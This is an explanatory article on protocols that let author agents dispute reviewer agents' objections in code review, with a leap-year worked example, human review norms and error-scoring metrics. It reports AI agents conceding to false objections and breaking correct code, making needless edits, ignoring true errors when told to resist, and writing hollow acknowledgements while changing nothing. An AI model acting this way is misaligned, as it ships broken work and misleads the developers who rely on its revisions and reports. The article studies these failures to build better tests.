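# How author agents can contest reviewer objections: protocols, evidence and costs

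## Why would an author agent need to contest an objection?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands, and chooses each step based on the results so far. Many teams that write software with such agents run two of them on the same change. An author agent writes the code, and a reviewer agent reads it and raises objections, which are specific claims that something in the work is wrong or missing. The author agent then revises the code to address the objections, and the result is accepted if it passes a test suite or a person approves it. The same arrangement works for reports and other prose, but code is the clearer example because anyone can run it and see what it does.

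Reviewers are sometimes wrong, so an author agent that obeys every objection will sometimes damage sound work. Under the usual arrangement, the agent has no good way to avoid this. A contest protocol is meant to provide one by requiring someone to dispute, test or judge an objection before a change replaces the original work.

### The pipeline in practice

Review by agents is already routine. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* relays figures from the code-hosting site GitHub showing that its Copilot assistant has run over 60 million reviews and that more than one review in five on the site involves an agent. *Closing the Agent Loop*, a post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a process in which the agent writes code, the reviewer catches problems, fixes go in automatically, and the automated build and tests run. The change is then ready for a person to look at.

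So the person comes last, sometimes deliberately. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approving a pull request (a proposed change that awaits merging) as "still a human call". But someone who arrives at that point sees the revised code. If the first draft was right and the revision is wrong, the draft is still in the history, but nobody has a particular reason to look for it.

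The roles vary slightly between systems. In the pipeline behind Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a separate fixer agent revises the code in a new session, without the first agent's conversation. The fixer takes the author's role with the code and the complaint, but not the reasoning behind the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the reviewer write the final program itself, with no separate revision step.

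### An instruction that presupposes the reviewer is right

Imbue's baseline instruction to its fixer was "Fix the issues identified in the review comments," which presupposes that the issues exist. On a literal reading, an agent fails at this task if it reads the code, concludes that an issue is imaginary and leaves the code alone.

Sometimes the output format closes off even a written protest. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, print the prompt that their author agent receives after a review on a programming benchmark. The agent must rewrite the complete code "addressing the review" and emit only the code, with no explanation. It could hand back the old code unchanged, but it would have nowhere to write down why. (Their system does let a critic agent challenge the reviewer before the author sees the review, so somebody can dispute the objection. It just isn't the agent that wrote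 the code.)

The stopping rule can have the same effect. In *MACGen* (2026), a multi-agent system for writing secure code, review and revision continue until the reviewer approves or the iterations run out. If the reviewer keeps rejecting a correct program, the author keeps revising it until the limit is reached. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a similar service, in which a separate grader agent checks work against a rubric and failed work goes back automatically for revision.

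Tools that leave a human developer in charge are less strict, but they allow little more discussion. Anthropic's *Code Review* comments on pull requests, and its findings don't block a merge, so a developer can ignore them. The service doesn't respond to replies; developers act on a finding by fixing the code and pushing the new version. It checks candidate findings against the code's behaviour before posting them, which should remove some false ones, but the author has no part in that check.

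A human author can reject a mistaken objection. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers answer comments from review agents, describes a case in which an agent claimed that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build. The developer dismissed the claim because the steps had never existed. An author agent instructed to fix the issues identified might well have added setup steps in response.

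The instruction also reinforces models' existing tendency to concede. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that language models give way more readily to a counterargument when a user raises it as a follow-up than when the same argument is presented beside their own answer for comparison.

Better instructions are a partial remedy. skills.sh's *receiving-code-review*, an instruction file for coding agents, tells the agent to verify feedback against the code before implementing anything, and to push back with technical reasons on suggestions that would break things. Softer wording also reduced the damage in Imbue's trials. But permission to disagree doesn't oblige the reviewer to answer, and it doesn't settle who prevails if neither side moves. An author that is allowed to skip any objection may also skip the true ones. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces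 Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, warns that an agent told to stand firm starts to ignore real mistakes.

### One objection, four outcomes

Suppose an author agent has written a function that takes text such as "2000-02-29" and returns a date, or raises an error if no such day exists. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The function applies the full rule and is correct.

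The reviewer agent objects: "This function fails on leap years. It rejects 29 February 2000."

The objection is wrong, but it would be right about an otherwise identical function whose author forgot the exception for years divisible by 400. That version treats every century year as an ordinary year, so it rejects 29 February 2000. The author's difficulty is that the reviewer's objection is equally confident, specific and plausible in both cases, so its wording doesn't show whether it is true.

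| | The author accepts the objection | The author rejects the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is right: the function lacks the 400-year exception | The author adds the exception, and 29 February 2000 now parses. | The author replies that it has already dealt with leap years. People born on 29 February 2000 still cannot enter their birthday. This is a wrongful rejection. |
| The objection is wrong: the function applies the full rule | The author decides that its century rule must be too strict and deletes it. The function now accepts 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. This is a wrongful acceptance, or capitulation. | The function stays as it was. The dispute has cost some time and computation. |

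An author agent can eliminate wrongful rejections by accepting every objection, or wrongful acceptances by ignoring every objection. A protocol is therefore useful only if it reduces one error without increasing the other. A claim that a method "prevents capitulation" means little unless we also know how many true objections the agent rejected when using it.

Which error matters more depends on the reviewer's precision, the share of its objections that are right. An author agent that accepts every objection makes one unwarranted change for every nine warranted ones if nine objections in ten are right, but seven for every three if only three in ten are right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 rarely raised false alarms but accepted about half of the wrong patches. With a reviewer like that, an author agent has few wrong objections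 to contest, and the larger problem is the defects the reviewer misses, which contesting objections does not address.

The table also classes every objection as right or wrong, but real ones can be less clear. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) sorts 17,500 comments by the review agent CodeRabbit that developers rejected, and in nearly a quarter of them the agent had criticised a compromise that the developer had chosen on purpose. The leap-year case could be similar if the program only handles appointments from this year on. The reviewer of the defective version would be right about the code, but the missing exception won't matter until 2400, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. Whether an objection is right depends on what the work is supposed to do, which a reviewer agent often has to guess.

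### A true objection is not the same as a better revision

A protocol can try to establish either whether the objection is true or whether the revised work is better than the original. In simple cases these questions have the same answer, but they require different checks, and their answers can differ.

Running the function on "2000-02-29" and checking whether it returns a date will show whether the leap-year objection is true. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls a disputed requirement "groundable" when an independent check available to the reviewer can determine whether it holds. The leap-year dispute easily meets that definition, but an objection that a variable name is misleading does not.

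Even a runnable test can be wrong. A reviewer that believes 1900 was a leap year could write a test that expects 29 February 1900 to parse, and the correct function would fail it only because the reviewer has the calendar wrong. *ExecCritic* (2026), a system that pairs coding agents with generated tests, includes a warning in its repair prompt that such a test may be "incomplete, over-specific, or wrong", and that a failure does not by itself prove the code is at fault.

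To find out whether the revision is better, one has to run both versions on a wide range of dates and compare the results. Xiang and colleagues similarly measure whether the final program is more correct than the writer's draft, rather than whether the reviewer's comments sound plausible. They count the drafts that review repaired separately from those it broke, because the two would cancel out in an overall pass rate.

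Suppose that the objection is true but the repair is bad. The agent that wrote the defective version sees that 29 February 2000 fails, agrees with the reviewer, and deletes the century rule entirely, so that every year divisible by 4 counts as a leap year. The date in the complaint now parses, but the new function is wrong about the three in every four century years that the old one got right. A check that tested only whether the objection was true, or only whether the failing date now works, would accept this revision.

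In one real case from Imbue, the reviewer reasonably asked for regression tests on a correct bug fix. The fixer added them, but it also rewrote some rounding arithmetic and broke a test that had passed. The reviewer can also suggest a bad repair. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a run in which code failed with a real error and the reviewer's suggested correction introduced another.

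In the opposite case, the objection is wrong but the edit is harmless. An author whose function is already correct responds to the complaint about 29 February 2000 by adding a line that explicitly treats 2000 as a leap year. The line is redundant and doesn't change how any date is parsed. This still counts as a wrongful acceptance, because the author changed its work in response to a false claim. It would not count as what Bui calls a "false reversal", which applies only when the criticism leads the author to break a requirement the work had met. Figures for the two are therefore not interchangeable, since a protocol might prevent nearly all of the breakage without reducing the number of needless edits.

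Even harmless edits create work. Somebody has to review and maintain the extra line, and the next reader will wonder what it is for. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Your Wish Is My Commit* about agents that kept refactoring clean code for as long as a simulated developer asked them to.

An edit alone also doesn't answer either question. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) found that, in artificial revision histories, counting an objection as resolved whenever the line it refers to had changed missed most of the problems that remained.

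Even when the two versions can be compared, it still matters whether the objection is true. Keeping the better version works well when the objection is wrong. But if the objection is true and the repair is bad, the better version is the original, which still rejects 29 February 2000. Someone then has to remember that the reviewer was right and try a different repair.

### The five protocols

The protocols also differ in where they put the burden of proof, meaning which side must produce evidence and loses if it can't.

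- A required failing test addresses whether the objection is true and puts the burden on the reviewer, who must supply a reproducing test: one that fails on the present code because of the alleged defect and passes once someone repairs it.
- A rebuttal round also addresses whether the objection is true, but divides the burden, since one side must answer the objection in writing and its maker must then defend or withdraw it while the work stays unchanged.
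- A confidence gate permits a revision only when an estimate of confidence, often the author's own, passes a threshold; it can address the truth of the objection or the quality of the repair, depending on what the estimate measures, and the burden falls on the case for changing the work.
- Independent re-verification brings in an agent or tool that took no part in the dispute, either to check the objection afresh, with the burden on the reviewer, or to compare the revised work with the original, with the burden on the revision.
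- Third-party adjudication usually addresses whether the objection is true, and has author and reviewer each argue their own case before an adjudicator (a third agent or a person), with a default rule to say who prevails if the evidence settles nothing.

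## How do human code reviewers settle disagreements, and what can agents borrow?

Several software projects have published rules for settling disputes over human code review. Tidyverse's *Handling pushback* is a chapter for people who review changes to a family of packages in the R programming language. When an author objects to a suggestion, the reviewer should first consider whether the author is right, since the author has often worked more closely with the code. If the argument makes sense, the reviewer should say so and drop the point. Otherwise, the reviewer should explain the suggestion further, showing that they understood the author's reply and adding new information, preferably supported by facts or a design or style guide. This can take a few rounds.

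Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* covers the author's side. The author begins by asking "Is the reviewer correct?", and if there is no way to tell, the reviewer probably needs to clarify the comment. An author who still disagrees after thinking it over replies with reasons, including anything the reviewer may not know about the users or the code. (The tidyverse chapter follows Google's wording closely in places, so the two guides aren't independent evidence of what works.)

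The Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough* says that authors don't have to agree with every change a reviewer suggests, but they do have to respond. A patch reposted without answers to the earlier comments will probably make no progress. Authors whose explanations fail to persuade should take time to reconsider, especially once other developers start siding with the reviewer.

### What the guides have in common

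In all three projects, the author and reviewer try to persuade each other before anyone with authority steps in. Google also limits what counts as a good reason. Its *Standard of Code Review*, which a developer's blog reproduces in *Entries for September 2025* (2025), ranks technical facts and data above opinions and personal preferences, and leaves matters of style to the style guide. According to the copy hosted by Slab, a maker of documentation software, the reviewer should accept the author's choice of design if the author can show, from data or sound engineering principles, that several designs are equally valid.

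Google's reviewers also put "Nit:" in front of comments the author may ignore, to separate them from those the author must resolve. Under the tidyverse's looser guidance, reviewers should keep pressing a point that prevents a real decline in the code, but shouldn't argue over every stylistic detail if the change already improves the package. Kernel developers give authors less freedom to ignore minor comments, and warn them to expect style requests that seem silly.

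When persuasion fails, the dispute goes to someone else. According to Slab's *Code Review Developer Guide*, Google takes it to a wider team discussion, a team lead or an engineering manager. Tidyverse reviewers first try a video call and record the outcome on the pull request, then ask a third team member to review the comments. Only the kernel's developers name a person, Andrew Morton, whom an author may approach once everything else has failed, though he may not agree with the author either.

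The tidyverse chapter also says that when an author concedes a point but promises to fix it later, reviewers should usually insist on the fix now, because postponed cleanup tends never to happen. The exception is an unrelated bug that the review exposes, for which someone should open a separate issue with a reproducible example. An agent's promise to fix something later is even less reliable if its session ends when the change merges.

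Google no longer maintains its guide in public. The repository became a read-only archive in November 2025, according to gu-log (2026). The advice is still useful, but it predates most review by agents.

### How often do human authors decline?

Most counts of how code authors respond to review comments come from two open-source communities, OpenStack (cloud-computing software) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). *Understanding Code Smell Detection via Code Review* (2021) examined OpenStack reviews that pointed out "code smells", signs of poor design such as duplicated code. In 66 reviews (5%) the code authors disagreed and left the code alone. In another 75 (6%) they neither replied nor changed anything, and in 274 (23%) they made the change without replying.

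*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) identified 614 security-related comments across both communities and found that most developers accepted the reviewer's opinion and solution. Those who left a defect in place mainly did so because they disagreed with the reviewer, or because they accepted that the defect was real but didn't think it was worth fixing now. *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023) looked at comments in which the reviewer had written some code, and found that most authors accepted those suggestions too. Those who didn't usually had a different opinion or thought the suggestion was flawed.

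Human authors change their code much less often in response to AI reviewers than to human ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from human reviewers led to a code change, compared with between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool. Authors may leave code unchanged for many reasons besides disagreement, so these figures don't directly measure how often they refuse. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* measures refusal more directly, using developers' feedback on 31,073 comments by the review agent CodeRabbit. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%.

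These counts don't show how often authors were right to decline. The studies mostly record what authors did and the reasons they gave, and an author who is wrong about the code will usually also believe that the reviewer is wrong. Someone would have to check each declined comment against what the code was supposed to do. CodeRabbit's 56.3% includes comments that developers rejected because they were redundant, out of scope or in conflict with what the developers intended, so it doesn't mean that over half its objections were false.

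The figures do show that human authors filter agents' review comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises earlier interview-style research in which developers treated AI comments as advice and used them selectively. An author agent told to fix every issue does not filter comments, even when they come from the same kind of tool that people overrule more than half the time.

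### The Superpowers skill, step by step

The nearest thing to a guide for author agents on pushing back against reviewers is the instruction file *receiving-code-review*. It is part of *Superpowers*, a collection of such files, called skills, maintained by Jesse Vincent and colleagues at Prime Radiant. An agent reads a skill when the task seems to call for it. Vincent released the collection in October 2025 as a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Willison, *Superpowers*).

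The text of *receiving-code-review* sets out six steps. Here they are with the leap-year objection from earlier, in which a reviewer claims that a correct function rejects 29 February 2000:

1. **Read.** The agent reads all the feedback before reacting to any of it.
2. **Understand.** It restates the requirement in its own words, or asks. Here, "2000-02-29" should return a date, and the reviewer believes that it raises an error. If one item in a list is unclear, the agent asks about it before implementing any of them, because the items may be related.
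3. **Verify.** It checks the claim against the code. It could run the function on that date and see a date come back.
4. **Evaluate.** It considers whether the suggestion is sound for this particular codebase. For reviewers other than its own user, it also checks whether the suggestion would break something, whether the present code has a reason behind it, whether the suggestion works on every supported platform and version, and whether the reviewer understands the context.
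5. **Respond.** It acknowledges the point in technical terms or pushes back with reasons. In this case it would report the result and point to the 400-year exception.
6. **Implement.** It makes accepted changes one at a time and tests each. Here there is nothing to change.

Most of the protection comes from the third step, which the skill only loosely specifies. An agent could run the function, or it could reread the code and decide that it has verified the claim. If it can't easily check the claim, it is supposed to say what it would need and ask whether to investigate, consult someone or proceed.

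The skill also bans certain replies. The agent must never write "You're absolutely right!" or "Great point!", thank the reviewer, or say it will implement a suggestion it hasn't verified. If a comment is correct, the agent should describe the fix, or just make it and let the reviewer see it in the code.

Vincent's skill gives agents almost the reverse of the advice given to people, because it has to slow down an agent that is about to agree with its reviewer. Kernel developers ask authors to thank their reviewers, and Google tells them never to answer in anger. Google's guide warns that an author who has just finished a piece of work can easily assume the comments are wrong, and its opening question is meant to slow that author down.

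Banning the phrases might do more than improve the tone. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so opening a reply with enthusiastic agreement makes it harder to refuse later in that reply. But an agent can avoid every banned phrase and still silently make the wrong edit. The skill even lists "Just start working" as an alternative to the phrases, which fits poorly with the rule to verify first.

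Then there is a list of occasions for pushback:

- the suggestion breaks something that works;
- the reviewer lacks the full context;
- the suggestion adds a feature that nobody uses;
- it is technically wrong for this set of tools;
- the present code exists for compatibility with older systems;
- the suggestion conflicts with the user's architectural decisions.

An agent can often run a test to see whether a change breaks something, or search the code to see whether a feature is unused. In one of the skill's examples, a reviewer asks for proper metrics tracking with a database and an export function. The agent finds that nothing calls the existing code and asks whether to remove it instead. The objection that a reviewer "lacks full context" is harder to check, and an agent could raise it against almost any comment.

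In another example, the objection is partly useful. A reviewer says to remove some legacy code. The agent finds that the code has to stay because the program still supports system versions too old for the newer interface. But it also notices a wrong identifier in that code and asks whether to fix it or drop support for the older versions. A simple choice between accepting and rejecting the comment would have missed the error.

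The skill also covers pushback that turns out to be wrong. The agent says what it checked and what it found, then makes the change, without a long apology or a defence of its earlier position. This could correct a wrongly rejected objection, but only if the agent or someone else finds the mistake.

Some of the human rules are missing from the skill or work less well for agents. Under the skill, the agent fixes blocking issues first, then typos and other simple problems, and there is no equivalent of "Nit:" that would let it leave a minor comment alone. To escalate, the agent stops and talks to the user, which makes sense while the user is at the keyboard. But according to the *Superpowers* page, agents often work on their own for a couple of hours at a time, so the agent needs another rule for handling the disputed change until the user returns.

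### Has anyone tested it?

The *receiving-code-review* skill appears to have no published controlled test. Tessl, a registry that evaluates skills, lists it with the note "No eval scenarios have been run". The *Superpowers* repository includes a system for testing how agents use its skills, but its front page reports no results. In *Lift drill into superpowers as evals/ harness* (2026), Vincent, writing under his GitHub username, obra, describes moving that system into the project. The scenarios he names include checks that agents load the right skill and that reviewer agents catch planted bugs. None of them gives an author agent a planted false objection to contest.

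The skill's project has about 271,000 stars on GitHub, and skills.sh counts about 235,600 installations of the skill file itself. People wanted something like it, but these figures don't measure whether agents that load it reject more false objections or more true ones.

Results for other skills are a reason for caution. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software-engineering skills by running the same tasks with and without each one, under four combinations of agent and model. It found no significant overall effect for 92 of them, while four helped and two did harm. The average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. With ten tasks per skill, the study could have missed modest effects.

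The skills that helped generally supplied a procedure that the agent would otherwise have skipped. One agent, for example, installed the tools needed to run a project's tests in only four of ten tasks without a testing skill, and in all ten with it. The other three combinations already did this nearly every time and gained no consistent benefit. I would expect something similar from *receiving-code-review*: 

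its verification step should help an agent that rarely runs the code before answering a reviewer, and do little for one that already does. Han and colleagues gave their agents specifications to meet, though, with no reviewer who might be wrong, so their results can't confirm this.

Two other comparisons are related to the question but don't answer it. The anonymous site claude-tool-benchmark ranked the whole Superpowers plugin last of nine tools, but it tested ordinary coding tasks, not responses to review. Imbue's trial of softer instructions involved a reviewer and reduced regressions, but the instructions were worded differently from Vincent's.

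### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Disagreement in code review can hurt the people involved. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, describe a Qt patch that one reviewer approved and another blocked, arguing that its scope had to be wider. The author never joined the discussion, abandoned the patch a month later, and never submitted another to that project. Research programmers in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) recalled antagonistic reviews and reviewers who simply stopped responding. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020), who studied bad experiences of review at Google, use "pushback" to mean what the author feels when receiving it, not the author's objection.

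Much of the human advice, such as moving to a video call to calm down, exists to manage this cost, and agents can do without it. But giving in too easily also has consequences for people. If a kernel patch breaks something that used to work, its author has to repair it or it will probably be removed, and the author may find it harder to get later work accepted. The Linux kernel documentation also warns that the community remembers developers who lose interest in their code after it merges. So a human author has a reason to resist a bad suggestion even when agreeing would be more pleasant. An agent whose task ends with the reviewer's approval has no comparable stake, unless its training or instructions provide one.

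Giving in to an objection is also less work when the reviewer supplies an edit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found code suggestions in 56.6% of the pull-request conversations it collected from AI agents and 20.8% of those from human reviewers.

How readily agents yield is less clear. Kim and Khashabi found that models concede too easily to a user's follow-up argument. But in *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues gave 10 models programming tasks with details hidden, so the models had to rely on feedback from a simulated user. They found the models "fairly robust to feedback that contains errors". Both findings could hold, because a simulated user who helps fill in a vague task is different from a reviewer who insists that finished code is broken.

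A bigger difference is that an author agent may not remember writing the code. The tidyverse reviewer gives the author a fair hearing because the author probably knows the code better. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, some developers answered a review agent by pointing out that the code already contained the fix it suggested. An author agent that still has its original conversation may also know the code better than its reviewer. A fixer that starts in a new session, as in Imbue's pipeline, has no more context than the reviewer, so there is little reason to favour its opinion.

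Kernel developers have a partial remedy, because their reviewers forget things too. Morton suggested that any review comment that doesn't lead to a code change should lead to a code comment. In the leap-year case, the author agent would note beside the century rule that 2000 is a leap year because it is divisible by 400, and perhaps name a test that covers the date. The next reviewer agent would see the answer without having seen the dispute. The comment should give a reason that someone can check, since a confident but mistaken comment could discourage later reviewers from reporting a real defect.

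Advice about second opinions is harder to apply to agents. A kernel author should reconsider when other developers side with the reviewer, and tidyverse authors can ask for a third person's view. Both rules assume that different people make somewhat different mistakes. If the author, the reviewer and the third agent all run on the same model, they may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

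The tidyverse rule for reviewers is easier to transfer to agents because it doesn't depend on reputation or memory. Under this rule, a reviewer agent that receives a reasoned reply would have to withdraw its objection or add information that answers the reply. *receiving-code-review* instructs only the author, so a pipeline would need to put the rule in the reviewer's instructions as well. For example, once the author of the correct date function had shown that 29 February 2000 parses, the reviewer would have to find an input that fails or drop the objection.

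## How can a contest protocol be scored on both kinds of error?

People who evaluate a system with a reviewer agent usually report the share of final outputs that are correct, or the reviewer's precision. Neither figure measures how often the author agent accepted wrong objections or rejected right ones, so they can't show whether a contest protocol works.

### What pass rates and precision leave out

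The final pass rate depends partly on the quality of the first draft, and repairs offset breakages. In one of Bui's experiments, a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash finished a patch and then received a complaint about one requirement. The final pass rate was 26.4% when the agent had written a private record of its claims and checks before the complaint arrived, compared with 13.5% without the record. But with the record, the agent left the code unedited after 10 of 26 valid bug reports, compared with 4 of 24 without it. The pass rates don't show this increase, though chance could explain some of it because there were so few reports.

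A reviewer's precision does not depend on how the author responds. If 60% of its objections are right, its precision is 60% whether the author acts on all of them or none.

Counting the damage that reviews cause can also mislead, because it leaves out wrong rejections that don't change the answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a small Gemini model answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 52 right. When the same model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 18 of those 52. As author, the model changed its answer in only three of the 18 cases, and all three became wrong. The damage was therefore three spoiled answers in 100, although the reviewer had wrongly rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

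Tanveer attributes the low damage to "revision inertia", meaning that the author mostly ignored the reviewer. His counts suggest that the author was more selective. Of the answers the reviewer rejected, the author changed 32 of the 41 that were wrong (78%) and 17% of those that were correct. Perhaps it solved each problem again and arrived at the same answer when its first solution had been sound. The experiment can't distinguish this from the author judging the criticism itself. Only nine of the 32 new answers were correct.

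### Two rates and a worked case

Always accepting or always rejecting eliminates one of the two errors, so a fair score needs a rate for each:

- **Wrongful acceptance rate** = wrongful acceptances ÷ all wrong objections
- **Wrongful rejection rate** = wrongful rejections ÷ all right objections

Suppose a reviewer raises 100 objections, 60 of them right and 40 wrong. A contest protocol leads the author to accept 90% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones.

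| | Accept all | Reject all | Contest protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right objections accepted | 60 | 0 | 54 |
| Right objections rejected (wrongful rejections) | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong objections accepted (wrongful acceptances) | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong objections rejected | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Wrongful acceptance rate | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Total errors | 40 | 60 | 16 |

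The protocol makes 16 errors, compared with 40 for accepting every objection and 60 for rejecting every objection. Of the 64 objections the author acts on, 84% are right.

The result would be different with a better reviewer. If 90 of the 100 objections were right, the same protocol would wrongly reject nine and wrongly accept two or three, for a total of 11 or 12 errors. An author that accepted all 100 would make ten.

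More generally, let *r* be the reviewer's precision, the share of its objections that are right. The protocol's error rate is 0.10*r* + 0.25(1 − *r*). Accepting every objection has an error rate of 1 − *r*, which equals the protocol's when *r* is about 0.88. Rejecting every objection has an error rate of *r*, which equals the protocol's when *r* is about 0.22. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the protocol beats both extremes only when precision is between roughly 22% and 88%. A team that tested the protocol with a poor reviewer and then bought a much better one could end up worse off than with no protocol.

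For tests of how models respond to pushback, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) similarly recommends reporting both how often models correct themselves and how often they give in. It also recommends checking a break-even condition before calling pushback harmful.

The two rates can be combined into one number. Bui uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong objections that an agent withstands and the share of right ones that it acts on successfully. If we count only whether the agent accepts or rejects each objection, the protocol in the table scores 82.5%, while accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all score 50%.

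Bui's results also show that scoring only capitulation can lead to choosing the method with the lowest balanced accuracy. In one experiment, simulated users sent four Gemini models a mixture of mistaken complaints and valid bug reports while the models were still writing code. Without any special instructions, the agents broke working requirements in 12.8% of the relevant cases and fixed 55.6% of the validly reported defects. Bui then tried six ways of restraining them. All six reduced both breakage and fixes, and none matched the original balanced accuracy of 0.714. Taking a majority vote among three sampled replies gave the lowest breakage, 5.7%, but it fixed only 30.6% of the defects and had the lowest balanced accuracy, 0.624.

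A single average still doesn't show which error rate has changed, so a test should also report both rates. If a protocol lowers one and raises the other, whether it is an improvement depends on the reviewer's precision and on how much harm each error does.

### A precise reviewer that the solver often ignored

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the reviewer and the response to it separately on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems, comparing a pipeline with peer discussion. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back. The executor receives the criticism in a separate advice field and can leave its answer unchanged. In peer discussion, three agents discuss a shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

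The same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, played every role in both arrangements and judged the submitted answers against reference solutions. Each arrangement could submit up to three answers per problem.

| | Pipeline | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Reviewer precision | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Share of wrong answers that the reviewer flagged | 0.754 | 0.872 |
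| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after a wrong answer was flagged | 0.051 | 0.286 |
| Correct answers that survived a false alarm | 0.921 | 0.708 |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its executor kept the same answer after about two-thirds of the useful criticisms, while the peers almost always changed theirs. If Yang and colleagues had reported precision alone, the pipeline would have looked better.

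An executor that can easily ignore criticism will also ignore some of the bad criticism. In the last row, the pipeline lost about 8% of the correct answers that its reviewer wrongly flagged, while the peers lost about 29%.

Net gain alone can make two very different processes look almost the same. Over the whole review stage, peer discussion corrected 25.7% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.5% of the right ones, while the pipeline corrected 11.0% and spoiled 3.5%. Their net gains were 6.7 and 5.8 percentage points, respectively.

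The scores also depend on what counts as "accepting" an objection. If any change of answer counts, balanced accuracy is 0.63 for the pipeline and 0.82 for the peers. If only a successful repair counts, as in Bui's version, the scores are 0.49 and 0.50. The peers' extra repairs roughly offset the extra correct answers they lost.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues call criticism useful whenever the answer under review was wrong, even if the criticism faulted a sound step. For example, a reviewer might miss that the date function wrongly rejects 29 February 2000 and complain instead about its handling of April, which is correct. An author that dismisses this objection has made no mistake, but the objection still counts as useful. The pipeline may have been right to dismiss some of the criticism it seems to neglect.

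Yang and colleagues also tried to make the executor heed the reviewer more. In one variant, it had to begin its response by acknowledging the reviewer's point. The share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and useful criticism changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time (20.0% in an appendix table). The executor could write the acknowledgement and still keep its answer. This suggests that telling an author agent to respond to every objection may produce only polite replies.

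A second variant put the criticism directly into the executor's working context, which raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that more direct presentation helps. However, useful criticism changed the next answer less often than in the original pipeline, though more often than in the failed acknowledgement variant. The rate was 22.7% or 24.7% (the table and chart differ). Yang and colleagues suggest that this variant may have solved some problems before the stage that the measure covers.

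Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate a single cause for the gap between the pipeline and the peers. The two arrangements differ in what each agent can see, who must approve an answer, how the prompts are worded and what the agents remember. Peer discussion also used about 616,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline. High uptake of useful criticism is also not enough to make a protocol better. When the team repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 model on 835 problems, the pipeline solved more, 65.6% against 58.7%, although useful criticism changed its answers only 9.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the peers.

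### Benchmarks that count both errors

Several recent benchmarks record changes from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right, though most use questions with short answers. In SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025), models answer mathematical and medical questions and then have their answers disputed. According to *FIGS* (2026), SycEval labels a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", but includes both in its overall sycophancy rate. *PARROT* (2025) reports that this rate was close to 58%, and that most of the changes counted as sycophancy were progressive.

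Code review benchmarks can be one-sided in a different way. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives a review tool's comments to a coding agent, then runs tests based on issues that human reviewers had raised. It doesn't directly evaluate other comments, so a tool could add several false objections without lowering its score, as long as the coding agent's response to them didn't break a test. Guo and colleagues do measure both a reviewer's catch rate and its over-rejection rate, but these describe the reviewer's decisions, not the author's.

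Bui's SWE-Pushback-Hidden appears to be the closest existing test of an author agent. In each of its 110 programming tasks, the agent finishes a patch, a reviewer challenges the patch on one requirement, and the test system privately runs a hidden test for that requirement. The challenge is valid if the patch fails the test and mistaken if it passes.

This test measures how often mistaken complaints lead to broken requirements, which is a narrower error than wrongful acceptance. The published counts allow a rough estimate of wrongful acceptance. In the 3.8 Flash experiment described earlier, subtracting the edits that followed valid reports from all edits leaves 25 edits after 28 other complaints without the private record, and 13 after 27 with it. The record also reduced the reported rate of breakage after mistaken complaints from 16.7% to 0%, but the agent still edited its code after about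 half of the complaints it had no reason to act on.

### Building a balanced test set

In a test set for contest protocols, the wording of an objection should give no clue to whether it is right. The simplest way to ensure this is to attach the same objection to a correct and a defective version of the same work, as in the leap-year case, so that tone, length and confidence are identical.

The set also needs wrong objections to defective work, such as the mistaken complaint about April. Otherwise, an author could score perfectly by working out whether its program had any bug, without considering the objection.

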